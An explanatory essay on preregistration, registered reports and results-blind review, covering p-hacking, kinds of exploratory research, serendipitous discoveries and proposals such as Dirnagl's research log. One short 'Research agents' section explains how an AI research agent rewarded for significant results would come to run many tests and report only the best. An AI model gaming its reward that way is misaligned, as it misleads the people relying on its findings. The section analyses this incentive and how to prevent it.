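# Exploratory research under preregistration and results-blind review

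## What results-blind review asks for, and what counts as exploratory work

Preregistration is a time-stamped public record of a study's hypotheses, methods and analysis plan that researchers make before they see the data. Results-blind review is review in which editors and referees decide on a study without knowing its results. Both practices spread because journals prefer clear, positive results and researchers' careers depend on publishing in them. From about 2010 on, attempts to repeat well-known experiments in psychology and biomedicine often failed. Reformers reasoned that if researchers got credit for the question and the plan, nobody would gain by distorting the results.

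Preregistration and results-blind review were designed for studies that test a hypothesis fixed in advance, using a fixed analysis, on data that did not suggest the hypothesis. Methodologists call this confirmatory research. Much scientific work begins without such a hypothesis and is meant to find patterns, questions, concepts or methods. This is usually called exploratory research, and critics say that preregistration and results-blind review serve it badly.

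### From public registries to registered reports

Chambers and Tzavella (2022), in *The past, present and future of Registered Reports*, trace the idea of writing the hypothesis down first to the logician Charles Peirce, who recommended it in 1878. Medicine began to require it with a 1997 US law that made researchers register some clinical trials. The public registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and by 2005 the main committee of medical journal editors was refusing unregistered trials.

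Outside medicine, researchers post their plans on sites such as the Open Science Framework. A good plan specifies how many participants the study needs, which ones the researchers will exclude, which measurement counts as the outcome and which statistical test they will run. *The Preregistration Revolution* (Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues, 2017) describes how a plan can go wrong. A researcher plans to test 100 infants but can recruit only 60, and some of them fall asleep during the session, which she had not planned for. She can still report what she changed and why, and readers can judge the change by comparing it with the original plan.

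Under ordinary preregistration, no referee has to review the plan, and no journal has promised to publish the results. In a registered report, by contrast, referees review the question and plan before data collection, and the journal accepts the article in principle whatever the results. Three journals, including the neuroscience journal *Cortex*, began offering the format in 2013.

At stage 1, the authors submit an introduction, their hypotheses, methods and analysis plan, and results from any pilot experiments. Referees judge whether the question is worth answering and whether the design could answer it, and they can ask for changes while changes are still possible. The Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that promotes the format, says in the guidance on its *Registered Reports* page that studies relying on significance tests must have at least a 90% chance of detecting an effect of the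 expected size if one exists. A final stage 1 decision takes about nine weeks on average, excluding the authors' revision time.

If the referees are satisfied, the journal grants in-principle acceptance, a commitment to publish as long as the authors follow the approved plan. The authors collect their data only after this acceptance.

At stage 2, the authors send back the same introduction and methods with results and a discussion added. Referees check that the authors kept to the plan and that the conclusions follow from the evidence. Referees may not reopen the question or the method. An editor can still reject the paper if the authors abandoned the protocol, or if a quality check they named at stage 1 failed, such as a control condition that should have produced a known effect and did not. This seldom happens. Chambers and Tzavella put the stage 2 rejection rate at zero for the three journals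 where Chambers handled such papers. The authors may also report unplanned analyses, but in a separate section headed "Exploratory Analyses".

More than 300 journals have offered Registered Reports. *Nature* had largely limited the format to confirmatory studies in cognitive neuroscience and the behavioural and social sciences, but in June 2026 it opened the format to every field it covers. According to the publisher's announcement, *Nature expands Registered Reports across all disciplines* (2026), the journal's Registered Reports can now also cover large-scale data collection and comparisons of methods, neither of which needs a hypothesis.

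### Finished studies with the results masked

Referees can also be blind to the results of a finished study. *Preventing the ends from justifying the means* (Button, Bal and colleagues, 2016) announced a trial of this at the journal *BMC Psychology*. Researchers do the study in the usual way, then submit a manuscript without its results and discussion. Referees judge the rationale and methods, and the journal accepts or rejects the manuscript on that basis. The results and discussion then go through a lighter second check. The journal's former editor told Rodgers (2017), in *Decisions, decisions*, that it can withdraw its acceptance only if these sections depart without good reason from the aims and methods the referees saw.

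For a special issue, the political science journal *Comparative Political Studies* tried a mixture of the two routes, considering both research designs and completed papers with all results removed. It received 19 submissions and published three. Findley, Jensen and colleagues (2016) report in *Can Results-Free Review Reduce Publication Bias?* that referees paid close attention to theory and design but had great difficulty deciding what a finding of no effect would mean. Almost all the submissions were experiments or statistical comparisons across many cases, and none came from scholars doing qualitative or interpretive work. With only 19 submissions, this may be partly chance, but it fits the complaint that the approach suits some kinds of research much better than others.

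Masking the results of a finished study is a weaker safeguard than a registered report because the authors have already seen the results. They may have tried a dozen analyses before writing up the one in the methods section, and a referee who sees only that section has no way to tell. Chambers and Tzavella make this point, and add that the review comes too late to improve the design. However, masking lets researchers start work without waiting for referees. They also don't need a plan before starting, so masking is easier to apply to exploratory research than a registered report.

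### What reformers want to prevent

Preregistration and results-blind review are mainly meant to prevent p-hacking, HARKing and the non-publication of null results. All three depend on the significance test. The researcher starts with a null hypothesis, usually that a treatment has no effect or that two things are unrelated, and computes a p-value, which is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis were true. By convention, a result with a p-value below 0.05 is "statistically significant", and one that misses this threshold is a null result.

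P-hacking means trying several analyses and reporting the one that reaches significance. A researcher might drop some outliers, add a control variable, or switch to another outcome measure. In *Big little lies*, Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023) catalogued 12 such strategies and simulated each on artificial data with no effect, so every significant result was a false positive. A single test would produce a false positive 5% of the time. When the simulated researcher could choose among ten uncorrelated outcome measures, the rate rose to roughly 40%, and larger samples did not reduce it.

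HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known", means presenting a hypothesis suggested by the results as if it had come first. It differs from p-hacking, in which the researcher adjusts the analysis until the result supports an existing hypothesis. The distinction isn't always clear in practice, and neither habit requires dishonesty. People who have seen an outcome tend to believe they would have predicted it.

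The third problem lies partly with journals. Button and colleagues describe a 1977 experiment in which the psychologist Michael Mahoney sent referees versions of one manuscript with the same introduction and methods but different later sections. Referees who saw positive results rated the paper nearly twice as highly as those who saw negative ones, and this held even for their ratings of the methods. Authors who expect this don't submit their null results, and the published record then makes effects look larger and more common than they are.

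Registered reports contain far more null results than ordinary articles. Chambers and Tzavella cite a comparison in psychology in which 56% of registered reports failed to confirm their first hypothesis, against 4% of ordinary articles. The review process probably explains some of that gap, but it may not explain all of it. Authors with a guarantee of publication may test riskier hypotheses, and careful authors may be more likely to choose the format.

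### Why the data behind a hypothesis cannot test it

Suppose a researcher gives people a treatment that does nothing, measures twenty unrelated things about them, and tests each at the 5% level. Each test has a 0.95 chance of correctly finding nothing. If the tests are independent, the chance that all twenty find nothing is 0.95^20, or about 0.36. The chance of at least one "finding" is therefore

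1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64.

So a useless treatment yields something to write about 64% of the time.

Suppose a researcher tests an ineffective treatment on twenty outcomes and finds a statistically significant improvement in sleep. If the researcher then forms the hypothesis that the treatment improves sleep and tests it on the same data, it is certain to pass, because the researcher chose it for that result. The p-value is still below 0.05 but no longer has its usual meaning. In a fresh group of people, the same hypothesis would have only a 5% chance of passing. The chance of a false alarm in the first group followed by a false confirmation in the second is about 0.64 × 0.05, or 3%. This is why researchers using split-phase designs explore one set of data and test what they found on another.

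A researcher who knows how many tests there were can correct for them without new data. With twenty tests, dividing the threshold by twenty, to 0.0025, brings the chance of any false finding back to just under 5%. But the number of tests is often unknowable. Nosek and colleagues imagine a biomedical researcher who predicts, vaguely, that a treatment will "improve health", looks at five health outcomes, and decides afterwards that the one showing a benefit was the most relevant. If each outcome has a 5% chance of showing a spurious benefit and the five are independent, the chance that at least one does is about 23%. Yet the researcher may have run only one formal test, chosen by glancing at a graph. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call this problem the garden of forking paths. The correction has to count the analyses the researcher would have run had the data looked different,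 and nobody has a list of those unless a preregistered plan supplied it in advance.

None of this makes the sleep result worthless. It is a perfectly good reason to run another study.

### Four kinds of exploratory work

The word "exploratory" covers several activities that share little except the lack of a hypothesis fixed in advance. *A critique of using the labels confirmatory and exploratory* (2022) notes that some writers use it for research without prior hypotheses and others for any unplanned analysis, and some scholars doubt that the division is useful at all. To decide whether a plan can come first, it helps to separate four cases.

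The mildest form of exploratory work is an unplanned analysis within a planned study. For example, a team registers a trial of a sleeping pill, finds no overall benefit, and notices while going through the data that patients over 70 slept longer. Registered reports already allow such results.

Other studies are open-ended from the start. Chambers and Tzavella give the example of a marine biologist who measures fish, plankton and organic particles to judge the health of an ecosystem, with no hypothesis about what the measurements will show. They think a registered report could still work, because the biologist can say beforehand how to collect the data and which readings would lead to which conclusion. Laboratory biology is often harder to plan. Dirnagl (2020), in *Preregistration of exploratory research*, describes researchers who start with a tentative plan and reach unexpected results by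 a route they had not anticipated.

Some discoveries happen by chance. In 1964 the radio astronomers Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson, working at Bell Labs in New Jersey, picked up a faint hiss that was the same whichever way they pointed their antenna. They checked the equipment and cleared out pigeon droppings, but the hiss remained. It turned out to be radiation left over from the early universe. They could not have submitted a plan to find it, because they were not looking for it.

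Finally, Dirnagl also counts building methods and instruments as exploration. In the mid-1980s Kary Mullis and colleagues at the company Cetus turned the polymerase chain reaction, a way of copying stretches of DNA, into a working tool. Each round of heating destroyed the enzyme they first used, so they switched to one from a bacterium that lives in hot springs. Their result was a procedure, and the way to test a procedure is to see whether it works when other people try it.

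Of the four cases, the 64% problem is worst for the patients over 70, where chance in one of many subgroups could explain the whole result. It also threatens any open-ended study that reports its most striking correlations. It hardly affects the hiss, which Penzias and Wilson could measure again any day, or the copying of DNA, which a laboratory can repeat within hours.

### Research agents

A research agent is an AI system that chooses, runs and reports experiments or analyses with little human direction. Anyone who trains or uses one has to decide what to reward. In training, the reward is a score, and behaviour that earns a high score becomes more likely. Outside training, the reward may be the rule people use to decide which of an agent's reports to keep and which agents to continue using.

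Rewarding good results encourages the practices described above, on a larger scale. Stefan and Schönbrodt limited their simulations to what seemed realistic for people. They assumed that researchers do not automate the search, know only a few ways to analyse their data, and can defend only a limited number of them. An agent that writes its own code can routinely automate the search and may have far more methods available. A hundred independent tests of true null hypotheses at the 5% level have a more than 99% chance of producing at least one false positive. If each significant result raises the score, training will favour an agent that runs the hundred tests and reports the best result, whether or not anybody intended that.

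The alternative is to score the plan before the agent runs anything, as stage 1 does. The agent then can't raise its score by searching through analyses afterwards. But an agent whose task is to look through a dataset for anything odd, or to tinker with a measuring tool until it works, may have very little to submit as a plan.

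## The case that results-blind review does not suit discovery

Critics of results-blind review argue that it favours researchers who already know what they are looking for. Different critics supply different parts of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. In discovery, the question takes shape during the work.
2. A referee who cannot see the results can judge only the question and the plan.
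3. Much of a discovery's value lies in the result.
4. So review based on the plan undervalues discovery.

The best-known critics were writing about preregistration in general, but Stephen Lindsay, then editor of the journal *Psychological Science*, replies in the Psychonomic Society's *Arguments for Preregistering Psychology Research* that they seem to have had registered reports in mind. A vague plan does no harm when nobody has to approve it, so the critics' argument applies when somebody uses the plan to decide whether to accept the work.

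### Questions that form during the work

In *Why Preregistration Makes Me Nervous*, the developmental psychologist Susan Goldin-Meadow recalls "a moment of panic" when she first heard of preregistration. By the time she wrote the column in 2016, as president of the Association for Psychological Science, she saw the value of registering a test but still feared that the practice would stifle discovery. Following the psychologists Solomon Asch and Paul Rozin, she divides research into two stages. Researchers should first find a phenomenon, describe it properly and learn how widely it holds, and only then ask what causes it. She thinks a registered plan suits the second stage but is hard to reconcile with the first, which Asch and Rozin thought psychologists were already rushing.

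Goldin-Meadow's main example is Jean Piaget, who watched how children learn to think about the world. He noticed, for instance, that young children believe there is more water after it is poured into a taller, thinner glass. Other researchers have seriously challenged his explanations, but the behaviour appears across cultures and generations, and researchers are still trying to explain it. Goldin-Meadow says Piaget could not have preregistered those first studies.

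Rozin replied beneath the column that most of his work is exploratory and that he often changes his mind about what he should be looking at. The natural study to register would be the first one he designs after exploring, but he wrote that even this usually turns out to be another pilot, because it reveals variables and ambiguities he had not foreseen. He thought preregistration would work better for a well-studied question with twenty studies on each side.

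The psychologist Richard Shiffrin went further in a 2018 talk, whose abstract appears in Bayesian Spectacles' *Don't Interfere with my Art*. He argued that science is "post hoc", that most progress comes from unexpected results, and that this counts against the general use of preregistration. In his view, much progress comes from building models of causes that explain patterns across many conditions, which differs from testing one effect. Shiffrin, Börner and Stigler (2017), in *Scientific progress despite irreproducibility*, had already urged reformers to apply their remedies selectively to avoid slowing science.

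Some scientists describe their research in much the same way. According to *Promoting and supporting credibility in neuroscience*, David Hubel, who shared a Nobel Prize with Torsten Wiesel for work on how the brain processes vision, called their research "by and large a huge fishing trip". A contributor to the Psychonomic Society's *Prediction, pre-specification and transparency* says they rarely know enough about a phenomenon to feel comfortable choosing an analysis before seeing the data.

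These testimonies don't establish how often discovery works this way. Rozin believes that "a fair percentage" of psychology's most influential studies could not have been preregistered, but gives no count. Famous successes are also a skewed sample, since people seldom write about exploratory research that found nothing.

Still, defenders of preregistration mostly accept that a question can form late. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, which favours detailed plans, says that exploring first can be more efficient when there is no clear theory or the data are complex. But the Bayesian Spectacles post, partly by Shiffrin's former student Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, argues that the importance of surprises does not support Shiffrin's conclusion, because a registered plan prevents neither unexpected results nor unplanned analyses. That seems right, and a definite prediction may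 even make a surprise easier to notice.

Lindsay replies differently in a comment on Goldin-Meadow's column. He imagines the preregistration that the young Jane Goodall might have written before going to watch chimpanzees at Gombe in Tanzania. She would plan to observe them unobtrusively and take notes, without set measures or predictions. Lindsay thinks even this preregistration would be useful, because it would remind Goodall, and show her readers, that she had not started with a hypothesis.

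Goodall's plan would serve as a record, but a journal asked to accept the study in principle would learn from it only that she wanted to watch chimpanzees. Lindsay largely concedes this, writing that registered reports are possible for purely exploratory research but do not seem apt for it. Chambers and Tzavella, the format's leading advocates, likewise say that registered reports are not designed to make such research more robust or transparent.

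We can also expect less from a plan when nobody is testing anything. Lakens (2024), in *New paper*, describes preregistration as a way for others to evaluate how severe a test was, meaning how likely a claim was to fail the test if it was false. Goodall's notes would contain no such test, so her plan would offer little beyond a reminder of what she had not predicted.

### What a fixed plan would have blocked

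A fixed plan would not have obstructed all of the chance discoveries that critics often cite. Ohid Yaqub, who studies innovation at the University of Sussex, searched the archive of the sociologist Robert Merton and gathered more than a hundred discoveries that somebody had called serendipitous. In *Serendipity*, Yaqub (2016) sorts them by whether the researchers had a particular problem in mind and what kind of problem the discovery solved. Yaqub names the four resulting types after Horace Walpole, Robert Merton, Vannevar Bush and Paula Stephan.

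In Walpolian serendipity, people look for one thing and find another. In the 1990s Pfizer was developing a drug to treat angina, a heart condition. The trials showed that the drug, now sold as Viagra, did little for angina but could treat erectile dysfunction. A registered plan would have done almost nothing to block this discovery. The company could have finished the angina trial, reported the other effect as an unplanned finding, and tested it in a new trial.

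Mertonian serendipity solves the original problem by an unexpected route. In 1948 the psychiatrist John Cade suspected that faulty processing of uric acid caused mania. Cade injected uric acid in the form of a lithium salt and saw dramatic effects, but the uric acid was irrelevant, and other lithium salts worked equally well. A fixed plan would have covered the first injections, but Cade would have had to wait for somebody to approve an amendment before trying other salts. Charles Goodyear had spent a decade trying to make rubber withstand heat when he accidentally let a mixture of rubber and sulphur touch a hot stove. In a strictly planned experiment, that sample would have counted as spoiled, and a careful assistant might have thrown it out.

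Bushian serendipity occurs when research solves an existing problem that nobody was working on. In 1879 the chemist Constantin Fahlberg was studying the general properties of sugar when he noticed that his sandwich tasted unusually sweet. He went back to the laboratory, tasted everything on his worktable and found saccharin. In 1895 Wilhelm Röntgen was repeating another physicist's experiments and tinkering with them when he noticed an unexplained glow that led him to X-rays. Neither man could have begun his work if he had first needed a hypothesis. Masking the results of the finished work would not have helped Röntgen either, because referees would have seen little more than a repetition of known experiments.

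In Stephanian serendipity, a researcher finds the answer to a question nobody has asked yet. In 1903 the chemist Édouard Bénédictus dropped a flask, which shattered but almost kept its shape because a solution had dried to a film inside it. He later learned that flying glass injured people in car accidents, and used the observation to develop safety glass. A plan could hardly have prevented the accident. But a referee would have had no reason to care about a proposal to study broken flasks, and might not have cared even after seeing the result.

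In most of these stories, a plan would have caused trouble before the work began or just after the surprise, when the researcher wanted to change course. One of Yaqub's examples is a stronger case against careful planning. Many scientists had measured how well bacteria survive ultraviolet light without noticing that survival is very different in daylight and in the dark. According to the biologist Max Delbrück, they missed this because they worked carefully and always used the same lighting. Albert Kelner and Renato Dulbecco found the effect when they put their plates sometimes near the window and sometimes not, though a good referee would have told them to keep the light constant.

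To reduce the delay after a surprise, Chambers and Tzavella suggest that reviewers follow a project in a shared online workspace and approve each new component as the work proceeds. The journal would extend its acceptance each time. They have in mind fields such as virology, where one experiment can lead to the next within days. Such a system might have let Cade move on quickly to other lithium salts, but it would not have helped a referee judge Röntgen's tinkering before the glow appeared.

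Yaqub required only that the stories be plausible, and Merton suspected that many such anecdotes were exaggerated or invented. The stories help identify the step at which a plan could interfere, but they are not evidence of how often it would.

### What referees do without results

The special issue of *Comparative Political Studies* offers some evidence of how referees behave when they see only the question and the plan. Nine of the 19 submissions proposed studies that nobody had yet run. The editors rejected eight submissions without review, and one author withdrew. The other ten went to referees, who recommended revisions to the three that were eventually published.

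Findley and colleagues, the issue's guest editors, were impressed by the reviews. Besides examining theory and design, referees asked whether authors knew enough about the country they were studying, and they rejected papers that listed many hypotheses to cover every possible outcome. One accepted paper tested whether images of an authoritarian ruler increase support for the regime in the United Arab Emirates. The journal published it although it found no evidence that they do. So referees can do useful work without seeing the results, at least when a study has a theory to test.

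The same habits would have disadvantaged open-ended work. The editors concluded that a design without a theory could not pass this kind of review. Referees also repeatedly asked whether a finding of no effect would advance the debate, and for many of the rejected papers the answer was no. The editors expected authors to adapt by testing two known theories against each other, giving a neglected theory a proper test, or extending an established line of research. They thought a new theory would probably do worse under such review.

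The editors predicted "a lot more normal science", using the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's term for research within an accepted framework. They disagreed about whether this would be bad. Some thought political science had too much grand theory and needed more patient testing. Others feared that the discipline would lose creative work on subjects such as inequality and migration, where they thought existing theory had already proved inadequate.

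The lack of qualitative submissions may have a deeper cause than referees' preferences. In many historical case studies, the researcher develops the theory by going back and forth between a hunch and the evidence. The editors argue that nobody can describe such a study without saying what the evidence showed, so there is no separate results section to remove. An ethnographer can say which village or archive she will visit, but often cannot list hypotheses before going. The editors think results-free review could work for case studies that test an existing model.

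The pilot was small, and authors chose whether to take part. The guest editors suggest that their call may have reached mainly experimentalists, or that qualitative researchers may have been put off by the journal's reputation for statistical work. They also did not send the same papers through ordinary review, so they could not tell whether the rejected papers would have fared better there. The pilot is therefore better evidence of what referees ask for when results are hidden than of what results-free review excludes. Jacobs (2019), a political scientist, observes that research on publication bias and its remedies has covered only a limited range of methods.

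### When the result is the contribution

Some of the political science referees objected that the direction and size of the results were a core part of a paper's contribution. Findley and colleagues illustrate the problem with a 2014 study which reported that canvassers had produced a large, lasting increase in support for gay marriage. The journal retracted it over alleged fraud, but the problem would also arise if an honest version had been submitted without results. The paper was interesting because of the size of the effect, which a referee could not have seen in the design. Earlier research suggested that canvassing has little effect, so a null result would have surprised nobody.

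Referees could still credit a proposed study for what it might find. If a study has a 1 in 50 chance of a discovery worth 100 points and is otherwise worth nothing, its expected value is 2 points, and a referee should prefer it to a safe study worth 1 point. So even if a study's value lies in its result, plan-based review undervalues discovery only if referees underestimate either the chance of a discovery or how much it would be worth. The critics' argument is strongest for open-ended work, because referees have little basis for estimating either.

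When a study does have a hypothesis, the usual remedy is to let authors report unplanned findings and label them. In a post on cogsci.nl, the cognitive scientist Sebastiaan Mathôt doubted that this was enough. He described an experiment that recorded people's eye movements as they looked at photographs. In half the trials the picture changed depending on where the person looked, and in the other half it did not. The changes did not have the predicted effect. But in the ordinary trials, which were there only for comparison, his team noticed a reliable pattern that nobody had predicted. As he understood preregistration, they would have to run a new study to predict what they had already found.

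The blogger Neuroskeptic, in *For Preregistration in Fundamental Research*, replied that the team had made two discoveries and should publish both. The failed prediction was informative because the researchers had good reasons for making it. They could report the other pattern too, if they said it was incidental. Neuroskeptic argued that if this sounded like a demotion, it was because scientists had long disguised incidental findings as predictions.

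This works for Mathôt's experiment, although under one early protocol he cites, authors could not base their conclusions entirely on unplanned analyses. It works because the experiment had a prediction that could get it through the first review. If the team had proposed only to record people looking at photographs and see what they found, they could have collected the same data and found the same pattern, but stage 1 referees would have had no hypothesis to assess. Permission to report unplanned findings therefore helps only when a study also has a hypothesis to test.

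Ordinary review can also serve exploratory studies badly. A 2018 post, Sarnecka Lab's *Talking About Registered Reports*, describes a hypothetical researcher who notices that some preschoolers count toy animals in Spanish and toy vehicles in English. According to the post, most journals would not publish the observation alone, so the researcher would search the literature for a theory and write as though she had predicted the pattern. Chambers, replying to Goldin-Meadow's column, claimed that registered reports may be the only format in which researchers can present exploratory analyses honestly. That claim overlooks formats made for exploration, but it weakens the critics' comparison with ordinary review, because referees who can see a discovery's result may still reward the story around it more than the discovery.

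Defenders also warn against trusting an unplanned result too much. The Bayesian Spectacles post holds that exploration destroys the meaning of p-values and other inferential statistics. That claim is too strong for very large effects. If a pattern has a p-value of one in a hundred million and the researcher could have tried a thousand analyses, multiplying the two still gives only 1 in 100,000, so a rough guess at the number of analyses is enough. A result with a p-value of 0.01 would no longer be significant after the same correction.

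### Whether registered reports are less novel

If judging plans favours safe work, registered reports should look less original than ordinary papers. Courtney Soderberg and colleagues tested this in 2021 by having 353 researchers rate 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary articles, according to the Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021). About half the ordinary articles had the same lead authors as the registered reports, and the rest were on similar topics and appeared in the same journals at around the same time.

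Each reviewer read one registered report and one matched article, in random order. They first read the introduction and methods and rated qualities such as the novelty of the question. They then read the results and rated what they had learned. Finally, they saw the title and abstract and judged the paper's overall quality and whether it would inspire new research. There were 19 ratings in all.

Registered reports scored higher on average than ordinary articles on every measure. The advantage was substantial for rigour and overall quality but slight for the novelty of the question and for inspiring new research. On those last two measures, the data were also compatible with a small advantage for ordinary articles. Chambers and Tzavella describe the two groups as statistically indistinguishable on novelty and creativity, and add that the overall results held among reviewers who were sceptical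 or neutral about the format.

This is good evidence against the claim that registered reports are noticeably duller than similar papers, especially since they contain so many more null results. But the comparison includes only papers that exist. Authors chose which studies to submit as registered reports, and they may have chosen questions they already thought promising. Matching by author helps account for differences between people, but one person's projects can still differ in how promising they are. The study also provides little evidence about open-ended research. Nearly all registered reports test hypotheses, and the ordinary articles were chosen to resemble them, so a project like Goodall's had little chance of entering either group.

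Assigning projects to formats at random would deal with the first of these problems. Nosek (2022) sought funding for such a trial in *NSF Science of Science Proposal*. To learn about discovery, however, a trial would need to recruit researchers who had no hypothesis yet and follow what they did after an unexpected result.

Evidence on ordinary preregistration is similar but weaker. In *Preregistration in practice*, a comparison of psychology studies, preregistered papers averaged 18.3 citations, compared with 15.1 for the others, and appeared in journals with higher impact factors. The citation difference had a p-value of 0.038 and was one of four exploratory comparisons, so it would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Citations are also a poor measure of discovery, and preregistered papers may have attracted attention for other reasons.

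A voluntary practice can become the standard by which people judge everything else. Defenders can fairly say that nobody has to submit a registered report, and Rozin thought preregistration could be useful as long as journals did not require it for publication. But Findley and colleagues feared that if some journals insisted on results-free review, political scientists would divide into two groups, with separate journals and unequal standing. In *I’ve Read the Evidence People Sent Me In Favor of Preregistration*, the psychologist Luke Conway (2026) complains that a colleague dismissed hundreds of older studies of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs and actions conflict, in favour of one failed preregistered replication.

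## The case for registering exploration and keeping a log

Many defenders of preregistration think existing schemes need only slight changes to serve exploratory work. They see a registration as a plan that researchers may depart from as long as they report it. At a 2024 workshop on preregistration at the Royal Society in London, some participants objected that researchers are "locked in" to whatever they register. The psychologist Moin Syed called this simply false, in a passage that Hilda Bastian quotes with approval in *Study Preregistration and Avoiding the Methods Fetish/Demonization Trap* (PLOS Blogs).

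In *Improving research on developmental psychopathology with Registered Reports*, Syed and Frankenhuis (2025) write that researchers who report unregistered analyses must draw weaker conclusions from them, and that the abstract may not present these findings without the planned tests. They accept that Registered Reports may not suit a truly exploratory study. But in their experience, researchers who say they are only exploring often have clear hypotheses, which they prefer to call "expectations".

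### Why a plan helps even when researchers change it

Lakens describes a severe test as one that a false claim would probably fail. Readers can still use a plan that the researchers did not follow, because it helps them judge whether a deviation hardly affected the test's severity or ruined it.

Suppose a team plans to test a drug on 60 mice. A freezer breaks down and spoils eight blood samples before anyone has measured them, so the team analyses 52. The team is a little less likely to detect a real effect, but no more likely to conclude that a useless drug works. Suppose instead that the team measures all 60 samples, finds no effect, and drops the eight mice that responded worst. A useless drug is now much more likely to appear to work. Both papers would report 52 mice, and a reader could tell them apart only by knowing the plan, what changed and when.

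Readers can sometimes calculate how much a choice made after seeing the data raises the false positive rate. A two-sided test at the 5% level can detect a difference in either direction. A researcher who first checks the direction of the difference, then runs a one-sided test in that direction, also at the 5% level, raises the false positive rate from 5% to 10%. If the registered plan specified a two-sided test, readers can see the switch by comparing the plan with the paper.

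Few readers make that comparison, and authors often don't report where they deviated from their plans. In 2021 Aline Claesen and colleagues checked the first 27 studies to earn a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. According to the PLOS Blogs post, only three either had no deviations or reported them all. Fourteen included unregistered analyses, and only three of those disclosed it. Some of the deviations were trivial or debatable, but finding them took a research project.

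Registered reports also allow less freedom than the defenders' general answer suggests. The journal *BMC Biology* warns authors that even minor departures from the approved procedures could lead to rejection at stage 2. Its editors may approve small changes, but a team that wants to change its experiments substantially must withdraw the paper and submit a new stage 1 plan. The publisher Elsevier lets authors change their methods after consulting the editor, provided the new method answers the original question. That condition rules out the kind of change Rozin described, in which a researcher learns by exploring that he should study something else.

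### Dirnagl's proposal

Dirnagl, a researcher at the Berlin Institute of Health, proposed a scheme in 2020 to allow for such changes. He compares laboratory biologists to the early explorers, who told the sovereigns financing their voyages where they intended to go and sent home reports of detours and disasters, which improved the maps for later voyages. Columbus set out for Asia and reached America, and biologists may also find something they weren't looking for.

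Before starting, the researchers would register a core question, which could be a hypothesis or a suspected mechanism. They would add tentative rules for choosing experiments and analyses, based on pilot data and published work. They could post this plan or submit it as stage 1 of a registered report. If they submitted it, referees could point out weak methods or overlooked studies before the team had used money and animals.

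Once work began, the researchers would update a log whenever new data arrived or they decided what to do next. They would explain why they had kept or omitted data, and they would include experiments that led nowhere. Reviewers could follow the log as it grew, or the team could keep it as an open laboratory notebook. Reviewers and readers of the finished paper would also have access to it.

Dirnagl complains that papers in leading journals begin paragraph after paragraph with "Next we …", as if each experiment had followed logically from the one before. A log would show the real order. Researchers would still sometimes switch outcomes, but Dirnagl expects this to lose its stigma once they do it openly. He also thinks a log would make researchers warier of their own claims, although he concedes that some might log their experiments selectively.

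A log shows how many analyses the team tried, which helps readers judge how easily chance could have produced an exploratory finding. It cannot make that finding severely tested, and the count leaves out the analyses the team would have run if the data had looked different.

### A log for an invented project

Suppose a laboratory notices that roundworms feeding on a certain soil bacterium survive heat longer than worms on ordinary food. The team registers its core question, which is what in the bacterium protects the worms, and two rules for the work. First, it will start with dead bacteria and look for a protective chemical only if the dead bacteria also protect the worms. Second, it will repeat any promising result in two fresh batches of worms and drop the idea if both repeats fail.

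| Week | What happened | What the team decided |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Dead bacteria protected the worms as well as living ones did. | Look for a chemical, following the first rule. |
| 5 | The team separated a bacterial extract into 12 parts, added each to ordinary food and tested it at two temperatures. Part 7 helped at the higher temperature (p = 0.004). | Repeat that test in two fresh batches. |
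| 6 | An incubator failed overnight and overheated one batch. | Discard the batch before anyone counts the survivors, and start another. |
| 9 | Part 7 had no effect in either fresh batch. | Drop part 7, following the second rule. |
| 10 | A student noticed that worms given the soil bacterium stayed at the edge of the dish, away from the food. | Ask whether the worms survive longer because they eat less. |
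| 11 | The team wrote a plan for a new experiment. | Give other worms less of their ordinary food and see whether they survive as long. |

The entry for week 5 changes how a reader should take the p-value of 0.004. Twelve parts at two temperatures make 24 comparisons. If none of the parts does anything and the comparisons are independent, the chance that at least one gives a p-value that low is

1 − 0.996^24 ≈ 0.09.

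So a result that would occur by chance in 1 of 250 single tests would turn up by chance in about 1 of 11 such searches. The week 6 entry is reassuring because its date shows that the team discarded the batch before knowing how many worms had survived.

Without a log, the team could publish a paper that began with the hypothesis that eating less protects worms from heat. The feeding experiment would still be a fair test, since it uses new worms. But readers would not learn about the failed search for a chemical, and another laboratory might spend nine weeks repeating it. In this example, at least, recording the failed search is more useful than recording where the successful idea came from.

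### Reviewing one experiment at a time

Dirnagl regards his scheme as a variant of incremental registration, which some journals already offer. According to *Registered Reports Q&A for Editors*, a guide for journals considering the format, authors can add experiments to a series as they go, and the journal grants in-principle acceptance each time. The worm team would submit its feeding experiment in week 11 and run it after approval. Alternatively, a stage 1 submission can include unregistered preliminary experiments, so the team could explore privately for ten weeks, then register only the feeding experiment and include the earlier work as background.

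Incremental registration differs from what the publishing services company Editage calls a programmatic registered report, in which one approved plan leads to several papers. That format suits a large survey that will run for years, because the researchers know at the start what they will collect, but it would not have helped the worm team.

Reviewing every step is slow. Chambers and Tzavella say that stage 1 review typically adds several months before research can begin. Even if each decision took only nine weeks, researchers running six experiments in series would wait 54 weeks for referees. Chambers and Tzavella propose letting reviewers approve each component in a shared online workspace, which Dirnagl calls rolling review. This would shorten the wait by eliminating the exchange of manuscripts.

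Reviewers can work fast when they have a reason to. In 2020 the journal *Royal Society Open Science* set up a network of reviewers for registered reports on COVID-19. Nearly 900 scientists joined and agreed to deliver reviews within 24 to 48 hours of accepting a request. The journal aimed to finish the first round of review in seven days, and it had published six completed studies from the network by the time Chambers and Tzavella wrote. Less urgent work, such as a laboratory's study of worms and soil bacteria, would probably attract fewer volunteer reviewers.

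Peer Community In Registered Reports, a free service that reviews plans independently of any journal, tries to save time by booking reviewers in advance. According to the PLOS Blogs post, researchers send a short summary a couple of months before the full plan is ready, and reviewers set aside dates and aim to finish in days. By 2024 about three dozen journals had committed to honouring the service's acceptances. Bastian could find no figures on its website for how long reviews actually took. Advance booking helps teams that know months ahead what they will want to do, but the worm team did not know in week 9 what it would want to do in week 11.

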